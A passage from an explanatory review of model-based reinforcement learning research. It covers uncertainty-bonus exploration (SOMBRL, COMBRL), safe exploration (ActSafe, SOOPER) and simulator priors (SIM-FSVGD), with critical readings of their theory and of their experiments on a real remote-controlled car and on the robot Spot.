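In 2020, Sham Kakade and colleagues proved a bound smaller than SOMBRL's by a factor of $\sqrt{\Gamma_N}$, for an algorithm that searches over plausible models. For an RBF kernel with three state coordinates and one action, that factor is about 125 after 1,000 episodes, ignoring constants. With a Matérn kernel of smoothness 5/2, which models rougher dynamics, the older bound is sublinear for up to four state and action coordinates in total, but SOMBRL's is sublinear for only up to two, so with three or four coordinates only the older bound gives a guarantee.

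In return, the planner needs one model and no additional controls, and any existing planner or policy-training method can maximize the new score. Sukhija and colleagues also prove bounds of a similar form for tasks with discounted rewards and no fixed end, and for agents that learn from one continuous run without resets. These agents refit their models only after gathering more than about one bit of information.

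Under the broader assumption of sub-Gaussian noise, SOMBRL has a theoretical advantage over H-UCRL. H-UCRL's bound contains the information quantity raised to a power that grows with the episode length, while in SOMBRL's bound the power stays at 3/2 if the agent plans with a smoothed version of the mean model. SOMBRL's bound still includes a factor that grows exponentially with the episode length, but this factor does not grow with the number of episodes.

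### The weight in practice

The theorem gives a formula for $\lambda_n$, but the experiments did not use it. With rewards and model uncertainty of at most 1, 200 steps, three state coordinates, $\beta = 2$ and a noise level of 0.1, the formula gives a weight of about 10,900. Sukhija and colleagues set the weight to 10 in their Gaussian process experiments. For most of the neural-network experiments, they used MaxInfoRL's automatic tuning, with uncertainty in place of information gain. With weights this far below the formula's value, the planner's score is not guaranteed to exceed the true reward. The proof explains why a bonus of this form makes sense, but the weight still has to be chosen or tuned.

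### SOMBRL in simulation

With Gaussian process models on Pendulum and MountainCar, SOMBRL learned better than H-UCRL and two greedy planners, with the shorter computing times given earlier. H-UCRL searches for the best case directly, and Sukhija and colleagues attribute its weaker results to the difficulty of that search.

For larger problems, they added the bonus to MBPO, which trains a SAC policy on both real and model-generated transitions. On sparse-reward versions of MountainCar and CartPole, the learner with the bonus succeeded where two greedy versions failed. It also did best on tasks with simulated four-legged and humanoid robots. It needed fewer interactions than MaxInfoRL, especially on the humanoid tasks, as expected of an agent that also trains on data from its model.

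The results with Dreamer, which learns from images and trains its policy on imagined trajectories, were more mixed. The bonus made little difference on most tasks, but it helped on Finger Spin. On the Atari game Venture, where rewards are sparse, Dreamer scored nothing without the bonus but learned to score with it. On Reacher Hard and Finger Turn Hard, however, plain Dreamer needed less data to learn.

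Sukhija and colleagues suspect that a smaller weight would have been enough on those two tasks. They started every task from the same value and relied on automatic tuning to adjust it. They also found that the tuning worked better with Dreamer when they added a term that pushes the weight down. So automatic tuning reduces the problem of the fixed weight but doesn't remove it. The increase in computing time was modest. With Dreamer, 100,000 steps took 46 minutes instead of 42, and with MBPO they took 13.7 minutes instead of 9.6.

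### Continuous time

Physical systems move continuously, and a fixed time step can hide what happens between measurements. *Sample-Efficient and Scalable Exploration in Continuous-Time RL* (Iten, Treven and colleagues, 2025) introduced COMBRL, which learns a differential equation for the system and maximizes the integral of reward plus weighted uncertainty. The paper's main theorem bounds the regret by $\mathcal{O}(\sqrt{\mathcal{I}_N^3 N})$, where $\mathcal{I}_N$ adds up the squared uncertainty along whole trajectories, including the stretches between measurements. This quantity depends on when the agent measures, and the guarantee holds only if the agent measures more densely in later episodes, for example $n$ times in episode $n$.

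On Pendulum and MountainCar, COMBRL matched or beat an earlier optimistic method for continuous time with about a third of the computation. Iten and colleagues also tested different values of the weight on four simulated robot tasks. Moderate values kept performance on the training task high and made the model more useful for tasks the agent had not trained on, while large values lowered performance on the training task. When the agent ignored the task reward altogether, its model gave the best results on the new tasks in all seven environments tested. This agrees with the OPAX experiments and means that the best weight also depends on whether the user will need the model for other tasks.

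### Uncertain and dangerous

None of these bonuses accounts for danger. A robot that has never gone over the edge of a staircase has no data about what happens there, so the bonus may be largest at the edge. A penalty for falling helps only if it outweighs the bonus, which is less likely when the bonus is weighted heavily enough to guarantee optimism.

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, answer this with a separate safety constraint, which requires the expected total cost of an episode, such as the number of collisions, to stay below a limit. The agent starts with at least one policy known to be safe, perhaps from a simulator or from demonstrations. It judges each policy by its highest expected cost under any plausible model, and it adds a new policy to its safe set only if the policy is close enough to one whose highest cost is below the limit by some margin. Within the safe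 set, it runs the policy that it expects to encounter the most uncertainty. The new data rule out some of the harmful models, so the safe set grows. After a fixed number of episodes, the agent starts maximizing the task reward. For Gaussian process models, As and colleagues prove that with high probability the agent stays within the limit throughout learning and finds a nearly optimal policy in a finite number of episodes. The limit applies to the expected cost, so a single episode can still exceed it. The proof does not cover the practical version, which uses neural networks. On image-based benchmarks, that version had significantly fewer violations than other methods and did well on hard exploration tasks.

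Later work makes more use of the initial safe policy. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) let the agent explore optimistically and hand control back to a cautious policy when necessary. They prove both safety during learning and a regret bound. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* removes the bonus and its weight. Its agent checks the safety constraints on a finite set of sampled models and explores through a constraint on epistemic uncertainty.

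## Using a simulator as prior knowledge, and what the real car showed

An agent that starts without prior knowledge has to use some of its data to learn elementary mechanics, such as that steering turns a car. Engineers already have equations for these mechanics, and a model that starts from them should need less data, even though they leave a lot out. SIM-FSVGD uses a crude simulator as the prior for a set of neural networks, which then depart from the simulator where real data contradict it.

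### From a pendulum simulator to a prior

Rothfuss and colleagues explain the method with a pendulum driven by a motor. A textbook equation gives its angular acceleration:

$$\ddot{q} = \frac{9.81\, m\, l \sin(q) + C_m u}{I}$$

Here $q$ is the angle from upright, $m$ the mass, $l$ the length, $I$ the moment of inertia, and $C_m$ the torque the motor produces per unit of input $u$. Predictions from this equation go wrong partly because the engineer doesn't know the exact values of the parameters $\phi = (m, l, C_m, I)$, though a plausible range for each is usually easy to give. The equation also omits air drag, friction and motor dynamics, so no choice of values would make it exact.

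The prior has one part for each problem. For the unknown values, the method draws $\phi$ at random from the plausible ranges and runs the simulator $g(z, \phi)$, where $z$ is again a state and an action. Each draw gives a complete function from inputs to next states, and many draws give a family of plausible pendulums. For the missing physics, the method adds a random function $\tilde{h}$, drawn from a Gaussian process with mean zero:

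$$h(z) = g(z, \phi) + \tilde{h}(z)$$

The user sets the size of $\tilde{h}$ and its lengthscale, the distance over which the simulator's errors stay similar. The lengthscale should be long for friction that slows the pendulum at every angle and short for a rough spot in the bearing that matters over a few degrees. If the user makes $\tilde{h}$ too small, the error bars will be too narrow where the simulator is wrong.

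The method needs only the simulator's outputs, so the simulator can be any program that returns a next state. Most Bayesian neural networks instead have a prior on their weights, typically a standard normal distribution, and it is very hard to tell what a distribution over thousands of weights implies about how a pendulum moves.

### One update of the networks

SIM-FSVGD builds on functional Stein variational gradient descent (FSVGD), an existing method that trains several networks together so that their spread represents the remaining uncertainty. One update goes as follows:

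1. Sample a set of inputs at random from the possible states and actions, and add the inputs from the real data.
2. Draw many functions from the prior, evaluate them at these inputs, and compute the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the results. From here on, the method treats the prior as a Gaussian with this mean and covariance.
3. For each network, with outputs $h_i$ at the sampled inputs, compute the direction that makes those outputs more probable. The prior contributes $-\Sigma^{-1}(h_i - \mu)$, a pull towards the simulator. Each observation $y$ contributes $(y - h_i)/\sigma^2$ at its own input, a pull towards the data.
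4. Average these directions over all $L$ networks, giving more weight to networks with similar outputs, and add a term that pushes the networks apart:

$$v_i = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[\kappa(h_l, h_i)\,\nabla_{h_l} \ln p(h_l \mid \mathcal{D}) + \nabla_{h_l}\kappa(h_l, h_i)\right]$$

5. Change the weights $\theta_i$ of each network so that its outputs move in the direction $v_i$:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \gamma \left(\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^{\top} v_i$$

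The function $\kappa$ measures how similar two networks' outputs are, and $\gamma$ is the step size. The 2024 paper has a minus sign in the last step, which would drive the networks away from the data. The same six researchers use a plus sign in an extended version, *Simulation Priors for Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (Treven, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025), where they call the method SimPEL.

Suppose that at some input the simulated outputs have a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, and the agent has observed a value of 3 there with a noise variance of 0.25. For a network that predicts 2.5, the prior term is −0.5 and the data term is +2, so the update raises the prediction. The two terms cancel at a prediction of 2.8. After ten observations averaging 3, they cancel at about 2.98, so the simulator has almost no influence left. Without the term that pushes the networks apart, they would all converge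 to the prediction where the prior and data terms cancel, and their disagreement would vanish.

Much of the simulator's value comes from the covariance matrix, which links predictions at different inputs. If a draw of $\phi$ gives the simulated pendulum a strong motor, the pendulum responds strongly at every angle. Observing one strong response therefore raises the predictions at angles the agent has never visited. With a generic Gaussian process prior, that observation would mostly affect predictions at nearby inputs.

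The Gaussian in step 2 is an approximation that fails when the prior has several distinct peaks, for example if the floor is either dry or icy but nothing in between. Treven and colleagues used an example with two peaks to test four ways of estimating the prior's influence. The Gaussian captured only one peak. A more flexible estimator captured both, but took about four times as long per update as the fastest alternative. The Gaussian worked well enough in practice that they used it in all their other experiments.

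### Other ways to use a simulator

The traditional approach, system identification, fits the parameters $\phi$ to real data. It needs little data because it fits few parameters, but it can't add physics that the simulator lacks. If the pendulum simulator leaves out friction, for example, more data will improve the estimate of the pendulum's mass but won't make the model account for friction.

Another approach fits the simulator first, then trains a second model on the residual, the difference between the simulator's predictions and the data. This can correct for missing physics, but it uses the simulator only for the prediction, not for the error bars. Treven and colleagues compared this approach with SIM-FSVGD by fitting a sine-like curve to two data points, with a simulator that produced sinusoids of various shapes. The residual method predicted the curve well everywhere, but away from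 the data its error bars were almost as wide as those of a learner with no simulator. SIM-FSVGD also predicted the curve well and had much narrower error bars. An agent with an exploration bonus will visit places that the simulator already describes well if its error bars there are needlessly wide.

Like SIM-FSVGD, domain randomisation draws many values of $\phi$, but it uses them to train one policy that works across all the simulated versions. The real system then has to resemble one of those versions. SIM-FSVGD instead treats the simulated versions as a starting point that real data can override.

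Rothfuss and colleagues compared their method with plain FSVGD, system identification and the residual method on a simulated pendulum, a simulated race car and the real car. They scored the models by negative log-likelihood, which penalizes wrong predictions and misleading error bars. With little data, SIM-FSVGD scored far better than the others. Its lead largely disappeared with more data, as expected if the data gradually override the prior.

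The two papers report different benefits from the added Gaussian process. In the 2024 experiments, leaving it out made predictions worse for both the pendulum and the race car. In the 2025 experiments, which also covered gene expression in single cells and the climate in a greenhouse, including it made a clear difference only for the pendulum. For the other simulated systems, varying $\phi$ gave enough flexibility to make up for the missing physics.

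### The car and the parking task

The real car is a small remote-controlled car with a high-torque motor, strong enough to make the tyres lose their grip. The controller sends steering and throttle commands 30 times a second, and an external motion-capture system tracks the car. A command takes about 80 milliseconds, or two and a half control steps, to have an effect. The car's next movement therefore depends on commands that haven't taken effect yet, as well as on its current position and speed, so the researchers added the last three commands to the state, increasing it from 6 numbers to 12.

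The simulator used for the prior is a kinematic bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one, and assumes that the wheels roll without slipping. The task is to turn the car by 180° and park it in reverse about 2 metres away. This typically makes the car drift, so the prior is wrong about the most important part of the manoeuvre. In the simulated version of the experiment, a more detailed model with tyre forces replaced the real car.

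Each trial had 20 episodes of 100 steps, or 3.3 seconds each, for a total of about 67 seconds of driving. Before each episode, the computer used SAC, which MaxInfoRL also builds on, to train a policy on the refitted model, with no exploration bonus.

On the real car, the learner with the simulator prior drove close to the target in the first episode, before it had any real data. By the tenth episode, after about half a minute of driving in total, it parked almost perfectly. Plain FSVGD, the same learner without the simulator, didn't move in the first episode and drove away from the target in the tenth. With the prior, the car needed about half as many episodes to learn the task, and the simulated car showed a similar gain.

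In the abstract, Rothfuss and colleagues describe this as less than half the data the state of the art needs. But plain FSVGD was the only other method that learned to park by driving. The researchers tested system identification and the residual method only on prediction error, so the trial doesn't show that SIM-FSVGD parks better than an agent using either of them. They also don't say how many times they repeated the trial on the real car, so it's hard to judge how much of the factor of two is due to luck.

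Treven and colleagues partly filled the first gap. They drove the car by hand to collect data, trained a model and a policy on that data, and tested the policy on the car. SimPEL earned the highest reward of all the methods, including system identification. A version with the more detailed tyre model as its prior also beat system identification, and matched plain FSVGD trained on five times as much data. Because a person chose the data, the result supports the prior but doesn't test exploration. For experiments in which the car learns as it drives, the 2025 paper again compares the method only with plain FSVGD.

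### Adding the bonus on the car

The reward in the 2024 trial made the task easier to learn. It rises as the car approaches the target, and a parameter called the margin sets how far away the car can still earn a useful reward. Rothfuss and colleagues used a margin of 20, so the agent could learn from even a poor attempt whether the car was getting closer. In the SOMBRL paper, Sukhija and colleagues reduced the margin and compared SIM-FSVGD with and without the uncertainty bonus. The simulator prior also affects this bonus, because the networks' predictions are initially uncertain only where the simulated cars disagree or the added Gaussian process allows for error.

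In simulation, the greedy learner kept up with the learner that had the bonus when both used the original reward, but it fell behind as the margin shrank and failed completely at the smallest margins. On the real car, with a margin of 5, the greedy learner succeeded in only one of five attempts, while the learner with the bonus learned to park within 20 episodes. So a good prior doesn't remove the need for exploration. The same kind of prior had sent the car towards the target in the first episode of the 2024 trial, but it usually failed to get the car moving once the reward was sparse.

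The evidence is still thin. The paper reports median results over five runs but doesn't say how many runs succeeded for the learner with the bonus. A gap this large in its favour would arise by chance about 2% of the time if it succeeded in all five, and about 10% of the time if it succeeded in four. The simulated results also favour the learner with the bonus, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

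The researchers also set the weight of the bonus by hand, lowering it linearly from 0.5 to 0 over the first ten episodes, after which the agent was purely greedy. They found that this schedule worked best, but they don't say whether they tuned it in simulation or on the car. If they tuned it on the car, the method needed more than 20 episodes of driving. In the theory, the weight grows as the agent collects data, so the regret bound doesn't apply to this trial.

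Sukhija and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, theirs is the first demonstration of optimistic exploration in model-based deep reinforcement learning for high-dimensional and real-world settings. Other groups had already trained robots on hardware with learned models, so the claim concerns only the optimism. It is reasonable if "optimistic" means that the agent gets a bonus derived from an optimistic algorithm. It is weaker if the word means what it does in the SOMBRL proof, which requires a much larger weight on the bonus. The claim also combines two sets of results. The high-dimensional tasks, such as a humanoid with 67 state coordinates, were all simulated, while the real car's state has 12.

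The parking trials also favoured the learner because external cameras supplied accurate positions and there was only one parking manoeuvre, with no obstacles. The papers report no runs on a second surface, although tyre grip is what the simulator leaves out and the agent has to learn. They also report no tests on a full-size vehicle, where the consequences of a failed drift would be far more serious than having to fetch the car.

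### A four-legged robot with an arm

*Learning More With Less* (Hoffman, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied SIM-FSVGD to Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot with an arm on its back. Coros is a co-author, so this is an extension of the work, not an independent replication. The task was loco-manipulation, in which a robot walks and uses its arm at the same time. Spot's built-in controller is proprietary, and the researchers could only send it velocity commands for the body and gripper and observe the results.

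Their prior for Spot was a hand-written model of how the body and gripper move, with 24 adjustable parameters. It left out forces, so it ignored how a swinging arm disturbs the body. They collected data by steering the robot with a game controller and a 3D mouse at 15 commands a second. They then used the learned model to train policies that moved the gripper along an ellipse and a helix. Unlike the car, Spot estimated its position from onboard sensors and cameras.

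The researchers repeated each experiment with three random seeds. At every training set size, policies trained with SIM-FSVGD followed both shapes more accurately than those trained with plain FSVGD or with the hand-written model fitted to the data. With 2,000 transitions, the average error on the ellipse was 147% higher for plain FSVGD and 153% higher for the fitted model than for SIM-FSVGD. Even with 5,000 transitions, plain FSVGD had a larger error than SIM-FSVGD with 1,000.

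At 15 commands a second, 2,000 transitions take just over two minutes to record, but the researchers drew them at random from a larger recording, so they probably covered more varied movements than two continuous minutes would. The researchers also used real data to choose plausible ranges for the 24 parameters. The comparison with the fitted model is the most valuable part of the study, because it tests on a moving robot what the 2024 car trial tested only by prediction error. As in the car experiments with hand-driven data, the agent did no exploring of its own.

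### A simulator as the source of a safe policy

A simulator can also supply a cautious policy to fall back on. SOOPER, the algorithm that Wendl and colleagues introduced in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, starts with such a policy and a budget for the total cost of an episode, like the limit in ActSafe. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the agent takes that action and then follows the cautious policy. If the sum reaches the budget, the cautious policy takes over instead. If the budget is 10 and the cost so far is 4, for example, the agent may take an action with an estimate of 5 but not one with an estimate of 7.

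To estimate cost pessimistically, SOOPER adds model uncertainty to the predicted cost, which makes unfamiliar states look dangerous. When it trains the exploring policy, it also adds the uncertainty to the reward, as SOMBRL does. During that training, an imagined run ends wherever the cautious policy would take over, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would collect from there. The agent therefore learns to avoid the handover when it can safely collect more reward by continuing. When Wendl and colleagues removed this rule for ending runs in two simulated tasks, the costs stayed high.

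The proof of safety during learning assumes that the model is calibrated and that the initial policy is safe. The regret bound grows as $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}$, compared with $\Gamma^{3/2}\sqrt{N}$ for SOMBRL. It is still sublinear for the RBF kernel, but not for a Matérn kernel of smoothness 5/2, even with one input dimension.

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a remote-controlled race car that received 60 commands a second, again with motion capture. This time the car had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The cautious policy came from a simulator. Over five runs with different random seeds, the agent ended up earning roughly twice the reward of the cautious policy, and the measured cost stayed within the budget throughout. The budget limits only the average total cost, so the car may still have touched a tyre.

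In a second trial, also with five runs, the researchers replaced the simulator with 25,000 transitions recorded on the real car and trained a cautious policy on them. SOOPER again improved on its starting policy while staying within the budget. On hardware, the researchers compared the agent only with its starting policy, so the trials show that the whole method works on a real car, but not how much of the improvement came from the exploration bonus.
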